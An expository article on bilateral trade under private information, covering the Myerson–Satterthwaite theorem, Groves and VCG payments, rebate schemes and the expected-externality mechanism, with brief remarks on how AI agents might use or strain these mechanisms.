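# Mechanisms for efficient trade under private information, and whether AI agents could use them

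## Why private information blocks efficient trade between two parties

Mechanism design studies how rules of exchange perform when participants hold private information. In its simplest problem, bilateral trade, one party owns an indivisible good that another may want to buy, and each privately knows what the good is worth to it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under broad conditions, no set of rules ensures that the two trade whenever both would benefit, if participation is voluntary and no outsider contributes money. The result applies to every bargaining procedure, including open haggling, sealed offers and arbitration.

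### The trading problem and its terms

The seller values the good at s and the buyer values it at b. If the good sells at price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. The price cancels when these are added, so their total gain is b − s, called the *gains from trade*. In the example used throughout, s and b are uniform on [0, 1], meaning every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and independent, meaning that knowing one value gives no information about the other.

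A party's *type* is what it privately knows, which here is its value. The parties have a *common prior* if they hold the same probability distribution over types and all know that they do. In the example, the buyer does not know s but knows that s is uniform, and the seller knows that the buyer knows this. *Quasilinear utility* means that a party's payoff is the value of the outcome plus money. A payment then shifts payoff between the parties without changing the total, which would not be true if a party's wealth affected how much it was willing to pay.

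A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports into an outcome and payments. It is *ex post efficient* if the good always ends up with whoever values it most, which here means that the parties trade exactly when b exceeds s. In the uniform example, they trade half the time and gain 1/3 on average when they do, so the expected gains from trade are 1/6. Economists call this full-information benchmark the *first best*.

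The difficulty is getting the buyer and seller to report their values honestly. Suppose a mechanism trades whenever the reported b exceeds the reported s, at the price halfway between the two. A buyer with value 0.8 who faces an honest seller expects to gain 0.16 by telling the truth. If the buyer reports r instead, the expected gain is 0.8r − 0.75r², which peaks at about 0.213 when r is about 0.53. With that report, the buyer misses every trade with a seller whose value lies between 0.53 and 0.8, but the lower price on the remaining trades more than makes up for the loss.

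A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully is each party's best choice on average when the other party also reports truthfully. It is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully is best whatever the other party reports, so neither party needs any beliefs about the other.

A *participation constraint* requires that nobody expects to lose by taking part, and its strictness depends on when the parties can still walk away. The ex ante constraint applies before they know their types, the interim constraint applies when each knows only its own, and the ex post constraint applies after everything is known. Myerson and Satterthwaite used the interim version, so a buyer who knows its own value but not the seller's must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

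*Budget balance* means that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. A weaker condition requires only that the mechanism need no subsidy, so the buyer may pay more than the seller receives and the mechanism can destroy, or burn, the difference. For Bayesian mechanisms with independent values, the weaker condition offers no advantage. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) describes a known reduction that turns any such mechanism into a balanced one, with the same trades and no loss to the traders. The paper's new result concerns randomized dominant-strategy mechanisms, where burning money can make both traders better off.

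### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes it possible to prove claims about every bargaining procedure, however many rounds, offers and threats it has, by studying one simple form. An equilibrium of a procedure is a pair of strategies where neither party gains by changing its own. For any such equilibrium, a referee can replace the procedure. Each party reports its value to the referee in confidence, and the referee works out what parties with those values would have done in the original equilibrium and imposes the resulting trade and price.

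If a buyer could gain by lying to the referee, they could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like a buyer with a different value. That is impossible because the original strategies were assumed to be an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium under the referee, with the same outcomes as before. So if no truthful mechanism of this kind is efficient, no bargaining procedure is efficient either.

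The Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* state that the principle holds only if the referee can commit to following the mechanism even after learning everyone's type, and if such mechanisms are feasible and cost nothing to run. The trading model also tacitly assumes that neither party can credibly prove its value, so each can always pretend to have a different one.

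### The theorem and its proof

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) assumes that the seller's and buyer's values are independent and that each is drawn from its own interval, with positive density throughout. If the intervals overlap, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, acceptable to every type at the interim stage, budget balanced and ex post efficient. The impossibility holds only when all four properties are required. Groves payments achieve efficiency but run a deficit, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found balanced, efficient mechanisms in which some types expect to lose.

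The proof is easiest to follow when both intervals are [0, 1]. Let F(t) be the probability that the seller's value is at most t, and G(t) the same for the buyer. Let q(b) be the probability that a buyer with value b gets the good, and U(b) that buyer's expected gain.

Incentive compatibility fixes how U changes with b. A buyer with value b who poses as one with a lower value b′ gets what that buyer gets, plus an extra b − b′ whenever it receives the good. Honesty must be at least as attractive, so U(b) ≥ U(b′) + (b − b′)q(b′). The low-value buyer must not want to pose as the high-value one either, which gives a second inequality, and together they read:

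(b − b′) q(b′) ≤ U(b) − U(b′) ≤ (b − b′) q(b)

Dividing by b − b′ and letting b′ approach b shows that the buyer's payoff rises with its value at the rate q(b). The rule for who trades when therefore determines the buyer's payoff at every value, apart from the constant U(0), and payments can change only that constant. Similarly, the seller's expected gain V(s) falls as s rises, at a rate equal to its probability of selling, and the free constant is V(1). The buyer with value 0 and the seller with value 1 are the *worst-off types*. Whatever other types receive above these constants is their *information rent*, the payoff they must have if they are to reveal their values.

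Now require efficiency. A buyer with value b gets the good whenever s is below b, so q(b) = F(b), and a seller with value s sells with probability 1 − G(s). This gives:

U(b) = U(0) + ∫ F(t) dt, from 0 to b

V(s) = V(1) + ∫ (1 − G(t)) dt, from s to 1

The slice of the buyer's integral at t adds to the rent only of buyers with values above t, who have probability 1 − G(t). The buyer's average rent is therefore D = ∫ (1 − G(t)) F(t) dt, taken from 0 to 1. The seller's slice at t adds to the rent only of sellers with values below t, who have probability F(t), so the seller's average rent is also D. The expected gains from trade are D as well, because the gain b − s is the length of the interval from s to b, and a point t lies in that interval with probability F(t)(1 − G(t)).

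With a balanced budget the parties' payoffs must add up to the gains from trade and no more. So U(0) + V(1) + 2D = D, and

U(0) + V(1) = −D = −∫ (1 − G(t)) F(t) dt

The right side is negative, so at least one of the worst-off types expects to lose and will refuse to take part. Efficient trade with honest reports requires paying each party, on average, the whole surplus, which is twice what the trade produces. When the two intervals differ, the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. In either case, the size of the integral is the smallest subsidy an outsider would need to provide to make efficient trade voluntary.

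### The uniform case

With uniform values on [0, 1], F(t) and G(t) both equal t, and the integral of (1 − t)t from 0 to 1 is 1/6. The smallest subsidy therefore equals the expected gains from efficient trade, which are also 1/6. A buyer with value b must receive an expected rent of b²/2, and a seller with value s must receive (1 − s)²/2. Each rent averages 1/6, so together they exceed the gains from trade by 1/6, which the subsidy must cover.

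The parties could raise the missing 1/6 themselves by each paying an entry fee of 1/12. Both would agree to this before learning their values, since each expects a rent of twice the fee, so the scheme satisfies the ex ante participation constraint. It fails the interim constraint because a buyer who knows its value b expects a rent of b²/2, which is less than the fee if b is below about 0.41. Those buyers do better by staying away, as do sellers with values above about 0.59.

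Since the first best is out of reach, the natural target is the *second best*, the largest expected gains from trade that the incentive, participation and budget constraints allow. To find it, Myerson and Satterthwaite derived a formula for U(0) + V(1) that holds for any trading rule, efficient or not. With g and f for the densities of the buyer's and seller's values, the sum equals the expected value, counted over the trades that take place, of

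[b − (1 − G(b))/g(b)] − [s + F(s)/f(s)]

The brackets hold the buyer's value and the seller's value after adjustment for the information rents that trading with them creates. Some trading rule is workable only if this expectation is not negative and if the buyer's chance of trading rises, and the seller's falls, with its value. (Either may also stay level.)

In the uniform case the expression becomes 2(b − s − 1/2), so the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the trades that occur. Efficient trade produces an average gap of only 1/3, so the mechanism has to drop some worthwhile trades. Dropping those with the smallest gaps loses the least value. If trade requires a gap of at least d, the average gap is (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under the best available rule, the good changes hands only when b exceeds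 s by at least 1/4.

The resulting gains are 9/64, which is 27/32 of the first best, or about 84%. The probability of trade falls from 1/2 to 9/32, so seven in every sixteen efficient trades are lost, but these are the least valuable ones. A profit-seeking broker who controlled the only channel between the two parties would set the required gap at 1/2 and reduce the gains to half of the first best.

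### The split-the-difference game

The buyer and seller can reach the second best here without a referee. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a game in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two offers. Otherwise, the seller keeps the good.

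Neither party should offer its true value. With uniform values, in one equilibrium the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12. The buyer's bid is a best response to the seller's strategy, which spreads asks evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who raises its bid p slightly wins a few more trades, each worth b − p, but pays half the increase on every trade it was already winning, those with asks between 1/4 and p. The two effects balance when b − p = (p − 1/4)/2, which gives p = 2b/3 + 1/12.

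The bid reaches the ask exactly when b − s ≥ 1/4. The worst-off types, buyers with value 0 and sellers with value 1, never trade and gain nothing, which is the minimum that voluntary participation requires. The game therefore achieves the second best, meaning that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better for this distribution of values. By the revelation principle, there is also a procedure that gives the same result with honest reporting. The parties report b and s to a referee, who orders trade at the price (b + s + 1/2)/3 when b − s ≥ 1/4.

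This success depends on the example and on which equilibrium the parties play. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) studied a family of sealed-offer games that includes this one. They proved that many equilibria exist for a class of beliefs, and that for all but exceptional beliefs these equilibria are inefficient even by the standard of the second best. Human subjects in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* still captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the equilibrium in which offers are linear in values.

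### How much is lost in the worst case

The 16% loss applies to the uniform distribution. The loss is larger for some other distributions, and for almost forty years nobody knew whether the second best could shrink to a negligible share of the first best. In *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021), Deng, Mao and colleagues proved that the second best is always at least 1/8.23 of the first best, or about 12%. They obtained this bound from two simple procedures, one in which the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price and one in which the buyer does. Yumou Fei raised the bound to 31.7% in 2022. No guarantee can exceed about 73.6%, because Liad Blumrosen and Yehonatan Mizrahi found examples in 2016 in which the second best keeps no more than that share.

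Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* by proving that the second best keeps at least half of the first-best gains for every pair of independent distributions, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Their worst cases are markets in which efficient trade is rare. The seller's value is almost always close to 1 and the buyer's almost always close to 0, with a small probability that the seller's is exactly 0 or the buyer's exactly 1. The second-best mechanism trades only at those extremes and forgoes the gains from trades in between. The share it keeps approaches one half as the distributions become more lopsided in a particular way.

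Achieving the second best requires exact knowledge of the prior. A simpler procedure is to toss a coin to decide which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof that this always achieves at least half of the second best. A party free to make any such offer does at least as well as it would under any other mechanism. Each party makes the offer half the time, so on average each gets at least half of its second-best payoff. The share of the first best that the coin toss guarantees is somewhere between 0.37 and 0.46. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, because the parties use their own knowledge of it when they make offers. Hartline points out that the revelation principle fails in this setting, because no mechanism that relies on truthful reports can guarantee any fixed share of the second best without knowledge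 of the prior.

The worst case is no worse with more traders. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, proved the same one-half bound for markets with many buyers and sellers, each of whom can trade with some of the others but makes at most one trade. If an outsider covers an expected deficit of 1% of the first-best gains, the guarantee rises from 50% to at least 56.6%, and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Guaranteeing full efficiency takes a subsidy of 100%, the same proportion as in the uniform example. Small subsidies therefore raise the guarantee disproportionately, which suggests that requiring exact efficiency is expensive.

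One half is also too low a guarantee for many ordinary distributions. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) gives a guarantee of about 72.5% when buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate, whatever the sellers' distributions. This condition means that the chance of a value being just at a given level, given that it is no lower, never falls as the level rises. The uniform distribution meets it. The 72.5% guarantee also holds in matching markets. When each buyer and each seller has only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9.

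### Where efficient trade remains possible

The theorem does not apply if the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's highest, because the two intervals do not overlap. Trade is then always efficient, and any price between those two values ensures that it happens.

The other exception, also from Myerson and Satterthwaite, can arise when values are concentrated at a few points. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. Trade is efficient only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and both then accept a price of 2. The rule "sell at price 2 if both are willing" is therefore efficient, voluntary and balanced, even though the ranges overlap.

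Efficient trade can be impossible even when each party has only a few possible values. Liu, Qin and Wang give the case of a seller whose value is 0 or 0.99 and a buyer whose value is 0.01 or 1, where the seller's low value and the buyer's high value each have probability 1/25. Trade is efficient in three of the four combinations, but no single price works for all three, because a buyer at 0.01 pays at most 0.01 and a seller at 0.99 accepts no less than 0.99. The second-best mechanism keeps 33/37 of the gains. In the 1-4 and 0-3 example, exact efficiency also becomes impossible once every value in the two intervals has positive density, however small. The loss can still be small, because a price of 2 captures nearly all the gains when nearly all the probability stays at the original four points.

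### The premises of the theorem

Apart from overlapping intervals and positive densities, the impossibility rests on these premises:

- One party owns the whole good at the start, so each knows in advance whether it will be selling or buying.
- Each party already knows its own value when it decides whether to take part.
- The two values are independent.
- A party's value does not depend on what the other party knows.
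- The parties meet once, over one good.
- They share a common prior, and the designer of the mechanism knows it.
- Utility is quasilinear, and each party can pay whatever the mechanism asks.
- No outsider supplies money.
- Each party chooses its report alone, without a side agreement.
- Neither party can prove its value or show the other how it will decide. For AI agents this premise is less secure than for people, because one program can in principle inspect another's code.

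## Groves payments, their deficits and the return of surpluses

A buyer and a seller can trade efficiently, even without a common prior, if an outsider supplies money. The payments that make this possible also work in auctions and in decisions about public works. They usually run a deficit in trade between a buyer and a seller but leave a surplus in some other problems. Since the late 1990s, economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to return that surplus without weakening anyone's incentive to be honest.

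### Why honest reports are optimal

Suppose a group has to choose one outcome from several. A *Groves mechanism*, named after the economist Theodore Groves, asks each participant what every outcome is worth to it and picks the outcome with the largest reported total. It then pays participant i the sum of the others' reported values for that outcome, plus a term h that may depend on the others' reports but not on i's. Participant i ends up with:

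(i's true value of the outcome) + (the others' reported values of the outcome) + h

Participant i cannot change h, so its report affects its payoff only by changing the outcome. Participant i wants the outcome that maximises the sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values, so i gets the outcome it wants by reporting truthfully. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

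Edward Clarke's version sets h equal to minus the total value that the others could have reached without i. Each participant then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value. With a single item for sale, this is William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Narahari, 2012), the bids are 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6. The winner pays 15 because the item would otherwise have gone to someone who valued it at 15. Economists call Clarke's version, and often the whole family, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG mechanism.

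Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that every efficient dominant-strategy mechanism is a Groves mechanism. As Narahari states it, the theorem requires that a participant could assign any combination of values to the outcomes. Trade is more restricted, since a buyer's type is one number and going without the good is always worth zero. Bengt Holmström extended the result to restricted domains in 1979. When values are drawn from an interval, the result follows from applying the payoff argument in the Myerson–Satterthwaite proof separately to each report the other party might make. The argument leaves a constant undetermined, which can depend only on the other party's report and is therefore the h term in the Groves payment.

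The result fails if the possible values have gaps. In the earlier example with seller values of 1 or 4 and buyer values of 0 or 3, the fixed price of 2 makes honesty a dominant strategy, but it is not a Groves mechanism. Groves payments would give each party 2 more when they trade than when they do not, but the fixed price gives each only 1 more.

Green and Laffont also proved that on the rich domain no choice of h balances the budget for every set of reports. The budget can be balanced if one participant's preferences are already known, because that participant has nothing to misreport and can absorb any surplus or deficit from the others' payments.

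### The deficit in bilateral trade

For a buyer and a seller, h can be set so that a party who does not trade pays and receives nothing. If b exceeds s, they trade, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. For example, a buyer with value 0.8 who meets a seller with value 0.5 pays 0.5, and the seller receives 0.8. Neither can improve its own price by lying. The buyer's bid determines only whether it buys at price s, and it gains from buying exactly when its value b is above s.

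Each party gains b − s, the whole of the gains from trade. The buyer pays b − s less than the seller receives, and an outsider has to cover the difference. In the uniform example this subsidy averages 1/6, which is the minimum needed. The outsider also faces the risk that the two might agree on false reports to enlarge the subsidy.

### When an efficient mechanism can pay for itself

Makowski and Mezzetti's *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms* (1994), Williams's *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (1999) and Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) turned this calculation into a general test. The test sets each participant's h so that the participant's worst-off type expects exactly its outside option, which is what it would have if it stayed away. An efficient mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible, voluntary at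 the interim stage and balanced exists if and only if everyone's expected payments then add up to zero or more.

The test assumes that utility is quasilinear, that types are independent, and that each participant knows its own values. Krishna and Perry allow a type to consist of many numbers, such as separate values for several goods, but the set of possible types must have no gaps. They give an example with a gap, an auction in which one bidder's value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Charging the upper group an entry fee of 1/6 keeps honesty optimal and raises more than the Groves payments do, so the test would not be reliable in this case.

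The test works because of *payoff equivalence*, which generalizes the step in the Myerson–Satterthwaite proof that fixed each party's expected payoff up to a constant. Any efficient Bayesian mechanism therefore gives a participant who knows only its own type the same expected payoff as some Groves mechanism. Participation is voluntary, so the constants must leave each participant's worst-off type with at least its outside option. The Groves mechanism that leaves it with exactly that collects as much money on average as any efficient voluntary mechanism can, so if it runs an expected deficit, they all do.

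Now suppose the Groves mechanism has an expected surplus. Krishna and Perry start from the expected-externality mechanism, which is efficient and balanced but can leave some types worse off than if they had stayed away. They add fixed transfers between the participants that sum to zero, chosen so that everyone except participant 1 gets the same expected payoff as under the Groves mechanism. Participant 1 gets its expected Groves payoff plus the expected surplus. Every participant's expected payoff is then at least as high as its outside option, and the budget still balances.

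Suppose the seller's value lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3. The worst-off buyer has value 2 and the worst-off seller has value 1, so the Groves mechanism charges the buyer 2 and gives the seller 1. This leaves a surplus of 1, so a balanced mechanism exists, as it must when the ranges do not overlap. If both values are instead uniformly distributed on [0, 1], the mechanism runs an expected deficit of 1/6 and the test fails.

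Groves payments can also leave a public project with a deficit. Suppose two people value a bridge at 0.8 and 0.6, and it costs 1. Each pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, so the first pays 0.4 and the second pays 0.2, leaving 0.4 of the cost unfunded. Krishna and Perry show that no efficient voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost of such a project if there is some chance that its total value exceeds its cost.

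The mechanism that collects the most money makes truth-telling a dominant strategy, so relaxing the requirement from dominant strategies to Bayesian incentive compatibility does not reduce the expected subsidy. It does allow the budget to balance every time, whereas a dominant-strategy mechanism may balance it only on average.

### Giving back a surplus

VCG payments are never negative when the participants are dividing something that none of them owns, because staying away yields nothing and the worst-off type values everything at zero. Krishna and Perry's example is a company that allocates scarce resources among its divisions. Such cases always pass the test, but the balanced mechanism that the test guarantees relies on a common prior. A designer who wants truth-telling to remain a dominant strategy has to use Groves payments, and can only try to return most of the money to the participants.

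Suppose three people value an unowned item at 4, 3 and 2. Vickrey's auction gives it to the first, who pays 3, and that money leaves the group. Splitting the payment equally among the three would undermine the incentive to bid truthfully, because the second bidder could raise their bid to 3.9 and increase everyone's share from 1 to 1.3.

Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo avoided this by making each rebate depend only on the other bids. Each of n bidders receives 1/n of what the auction would have raised without that bidder, which is 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. Guo (2009), in *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions*, works through the example. The bidders who bid 4 and 3 each receive 2/3 and the one who bid 2 receives 1. The rebates therefore total 7/3, and 22% of the 3 collected is lost. The rebates cannot exceed the money collected,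 because removing a bidder cannot raise the price. In the worst case, when the third-highest bid is zero, the scheme returns a share of 1 − 2/n.

Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Hervé Moulin, working independently, found how to do better. They attach a weight to each of the other bids and choose the weights that maximise the guarantee. With one item and four bidders, each receives 2/7 of the second-highest other bid minus 1/7 of the third-highest. If the bids in descending order are v1 to v4, the total returned is:

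(4/7)v2 + (3/7)(v3 − v4)

The auction collects v2. The second term is always between 0 and (3/7)v2, so the scheme always returns between 4/7 and all of the money. Bailey and Cavallo's rule guarantees only 1/2 with four bidders. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (Gujar and Narahari, 2011) gives the guaranteed share for one item and n bidders as 1 − (n − 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1), so the share not returned shrinks very fast as bidders join.

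| Bidders | Guaranteed return, Bailey–Cavallo | Guaranteed return, worst-case optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 6 | 67% | 84% |
| 8 | 75% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% |
| 15 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.996% |

No deterministic rule that treats bidders alike can guarantee more while keeping truthful bidding a dominant strategy, allocating efficiently and avoiding a deficit. Moulin set out instead to minimise the money lost relative to the value of the allocation, and arrived at the same rule for bidders who want one unit each and must not lose by taking part.

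A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can still return less for some bids. With bids of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the worst-case optimal rule returns about 2.14 of the 3 collected, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule returns 2.5.

The guarantees also depend on what is for sale. *VCG Redistribution with Gross Substitutes* (Guo, 2011) shows that, with n bidders and m different items, Cavallo's rule returns at least (n − m − 1)/n of the payments if a rise in the price of some items never reduces a bidder's demand for the others. If items can be worth more together than separately, no scheme can guarantee to return any of the payments.

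Rebates create a further problem if one bidder can pose as several. In the example with values 4, 3 and 2, if the lowest bidder enters its bid of 2 under two identities, the formula counts four bidders and gives each identity 3/4, so the bidder collects 1.5 instead of 1. An AI agent that can open accounts at no cost could do this easily, so a rebate scheme among such agents would need a reliable way to link accounts to their owners. This follows from the formula, not from any experiment with AI agents.

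### Public projects and learned rebate rules

Rebates for public projects have proved harder to design. In the standard version, n people decide whether to build something that costs 1, and each keeps 1/n if they do not build it. The designer looks for the rebate rule with the highest *worst-case efficiency ratio*, the share of the greatest possible total utility that the group is certain to keep. This version has no participation constraint, so the impossibility result for the bridge does not apply.

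Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small neural networks as rebate rules and used an exact search to find the reports on which each one did worst. The rules' worst-case ratios came within 0.0001 of the upper bounds, which are 2/3 for four people and 5/7 for five. The exact search was needed because random testing can overstate the worst-case ratio. For ten people, one rule's true ratio was 0.685, but a test on 10,000 random sets of reports put it at 0.765.

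In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) proved that the ratio can approach 1 for large groups without restrictions on how finely people report their values. This had been an open question since 2012. The ideal rebate depends on the total of all reports, but a person's rebate must not depend on their own report. Guo's rule replaces the missing report with draws from the other reports, estimates the error this causes, then estimates the error in that estimate, and so on. A small surcharge then rules out a deficit. The loss falls only in proportion to 1/log log n, where n is the group size, so the guarantee is informative only for groups in the thousands. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the construction and the first proof, which Guo then rewrote and checked line by line.

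In *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks*, Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar (2018) trained neural networks to design rebates for auctions. The networks matched the known optimal rules and, for identical items, returned more on average than the best rule that is linear in the bids.

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) uses a language model to write rebate rules as short programs, because neural networks are hard to interpret. An evolutionary search kept the best programs, and a correction step cut any rebates that would have caused a deficit. With two identical items and four bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the auction collects 0.8 on average. A rule derived by hand returned 0.49 of this, the language model's best program 0.58 and a neural network 0.63. When the language model imitated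 the network, its program returned 0.59. The learned rules were tuned to this one distribution, so their advantage could shrink on others.

Rebates can only return money that a mechanism has already collected. They cannot help a buyer and seller whose values overlap, because in that case the Groves mechanism pays out more than it takes in.

### What many traders change

The impossibility remains when there are more traders. Williams extended Myerson and Satterthwaite's result to bargaining among many parties, and *Two-sided matching, private information, and the impossibility of ex post efficient trade* extends it to all markets that match buyers and sellers one to one. But the share of the gains that traders must give up becomes small as their number grows.

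Suppose that three buyers value a good at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and that three sellers, each with one unit, value it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The efficient outcome is two trades, with a total gain of 0.9. Under Groves payments, each successful buyer pays 0.5 and each successful seller receives 0.6, which leaves a deficit of 0.2.

In 1992 Preston McAfee proposed a double auction that avoids the deficit by giving up, at most, the least valuable efficient trade. It first tries a price halfway between the values of the best buyer and the best seller left out of the efficient trades. If everyone in the efficient trades accepts that price, they all trade at it. In the example, the two values are 0.2 and 0.7, so the price is 0.45, which the seller at 0.5 would refuse. The auction then cancels the trade between the buyer at 0.6 and the seller at 0.5 and uses their values as prices for the remaining trade.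 The buyer at 0.9 pays 0.6 and the seller at 0.1 receives 0.5. The organiser keeps the difference of 0.1, and the total gain from trade is 0.8 out of a possible 0.9.

In McAfee's auction, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, nobody loses by taking part, and no prior is needed. The auction can lose at most the least valuable efficient trade. With k efficient trades, that trade accounts for at most 1/k of the gains, so the loss becomes negligible in a large market. With one buyer and one seller, no other trader's value is available to set the price. If 0 and 1 replace the missing values, the auction becomes a fixed price of 1/2, which captures three quarters of the gains in the uniform example.

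A mechanism tailored to the prior does better still. Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite calculated in 1989 that with six buyers, six sellers and uniform values, the second best reaches 99.31% of the first-best gains. The loss is less than a twentieth of the loss with a single buyer and seller. The improvement requires goods that are close substitutes, such as identical hours of computing time that six AI agents buy from six others. Two agents negotiating over a unique contract would not get this improvement, however capable they were.

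## The expected-externality mechanism

If neither party can walk away, a buyer and a seller who share a prior can trade efficiently, report honestly and balance their budget every time. In 1975, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that achieve this, and Kenneth Arrow found them independently in a paper published in 1979. The payments reward each participant for the average effect of its report on everyone else, hence the name *expected-externality mechanism*.

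### How the budget balances

A Groves mechanism pays each participant the others' reported value of the outcome. The seller cannot fund the buyer's payment, because the seller could then reduce that payment by changing its own report. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoided this problem by paying each participant an average of the others' value, which the others' reports cannot change.

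Suppose n participants report their types. For participant i, the mechanism takes i's report as given and works out the efficient outcome for every combination of types the others might have. It then averages, using the prior, what those outcomes would be worth to the others. Call this average g_i. It varies with i's report but not with anyone else's. Participant i receives g_i and pays an equal share of the other participants' averages:

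payment to i = g_i − (sum of g_j over all other participants j) / (n − 1)

The payments sum to zero whatever anyone reports, because participant i receives g_i and each of the n − 1 others pays 1/(n − 1) of it.

Participant i's report affects its payoff through the outcome and through g_i. The sum it pays to the others depends only on their reports. If the others are honest, i's expected payoff is therefore a constant plus the average of

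(i's true value of the outcome) + (the others' true value of the outcome)

An honest report maximizes this sum whatever the others' types, as with Groves payments, so it also maximizes the sum on average. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium.

In the previous section's bridge example, two people value the bridge at 0.8 and 0.6, it costs 1, and Groves payments left 0.4 of the cost unfunded. Suppose instead that their values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and that each starts by paying half the cost. A person who reports v gets the bridge built whenever the other's value exceeds 1 − v, so the other's average benefit, net of half the cost, is v(1 − v)/2. This is 0.08 for the first person's report and 0.12 for the second's. Each person receives the amount for their own report from the other, so the first pays 0.5 − 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.54, the second pays 0.46, and the bridge is fully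 funded. The first person's report has a smaller average benefit because a report of 0.8 gets the bridge built even when the other values it at only 0.3 and would rather not pay half.

### The uniform example in full

In bilateral trade, count both parties' payoffs from a starting point of no trade, so that a seller who parts with the good loses s. A buyer who reports b obtains the good from every seller with a value below b, which costs the seller b²/2 on average. A seller who reports s gives the good to every buyer with a value above s, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 to the buyer on average. The buyer's g is therefore −b²/2, the seller's is (1 − s²)/2, and the buyer pays the seller

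1/2 + (b² − s²)/2

These payments favour the seller, who gains 1/3 on average while the buyer loses 1/6. The imbalance comes from the choice of starting point. Crediting the seller with s for keeping the good, instead of charging it s for giving the good up, removes the 1/2 from the formula and reverses the two averages. A constant does not affect anyone's incentives, so the parties can choose the one halfway between. The buyer then pays

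1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

and does so whether or not the good changes hands. A negative amount means that the seller pays the buyer.

A buyer with value b who reports r gets the good with probability r. The average of s² is 1/3, so the buyer expects to pay 1/12 + r²/2, and its expected payoff is

br − r²/2 − 1/12

This is largest at r = b, where it equals b²/2 − 1/12. Any other report costs the buyer (b − r)²/2. The buyer with value 0.8 gained by reporting 0.53 when the price was halfway between the reports, but would lose about 0.036 by doing so here.

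A seller who reports r sells with probability 1 − r and expects to receive 5/12 − r²/2. Its expected payoff is 5/12 − r²/2 − s(1 − r), which is largest at r = s, where it equals (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Each side gains 1/12 on average over all types, so together they gain 1/6, which equals the first-best gain from trade.

### Losses after the fact

A party can still lose once both values are known. With b = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the buyer pays 0.445 for a good that the seller values at 0.5. With b = 0.3 and s = 0.6, there is no trade, but the buyer still pays 0.115.

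Other balanced payments can soften these losses. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that a designer may add transfers if they sum to zero and each participant's expected transfer does not depend on its own report. For two people, they derived a version where each person receives half the actual gains, plus half the difference between the gains that person would have expected knowing only their own type and the gains the other would have expected knowing only theirs.

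Under this version, the parties in the uniform example trade at the price halfway between their values whenever b exceeds s. Whether or not they trade, the seller also pays the buyer b²/4, and the buyer pays the seller (1 − s)²/4. The halfway price alone would give the buyer an incentive to understate its value. The b²/4 payment rises with the buyer's report and is exactly large enough to remove that incentive. The table compares the two versions.

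| Buyer's value, seller's value | Trade? | Original payments: buyer's gain, seller's gain | Halfway price with rewards: buyer's gain, seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | Yes | 0.355, −0.055 | 0.248, 0.053 |
| 0.95, 0.9 | Yes | 0.65, −0.60 | 0.25, −0.20 |
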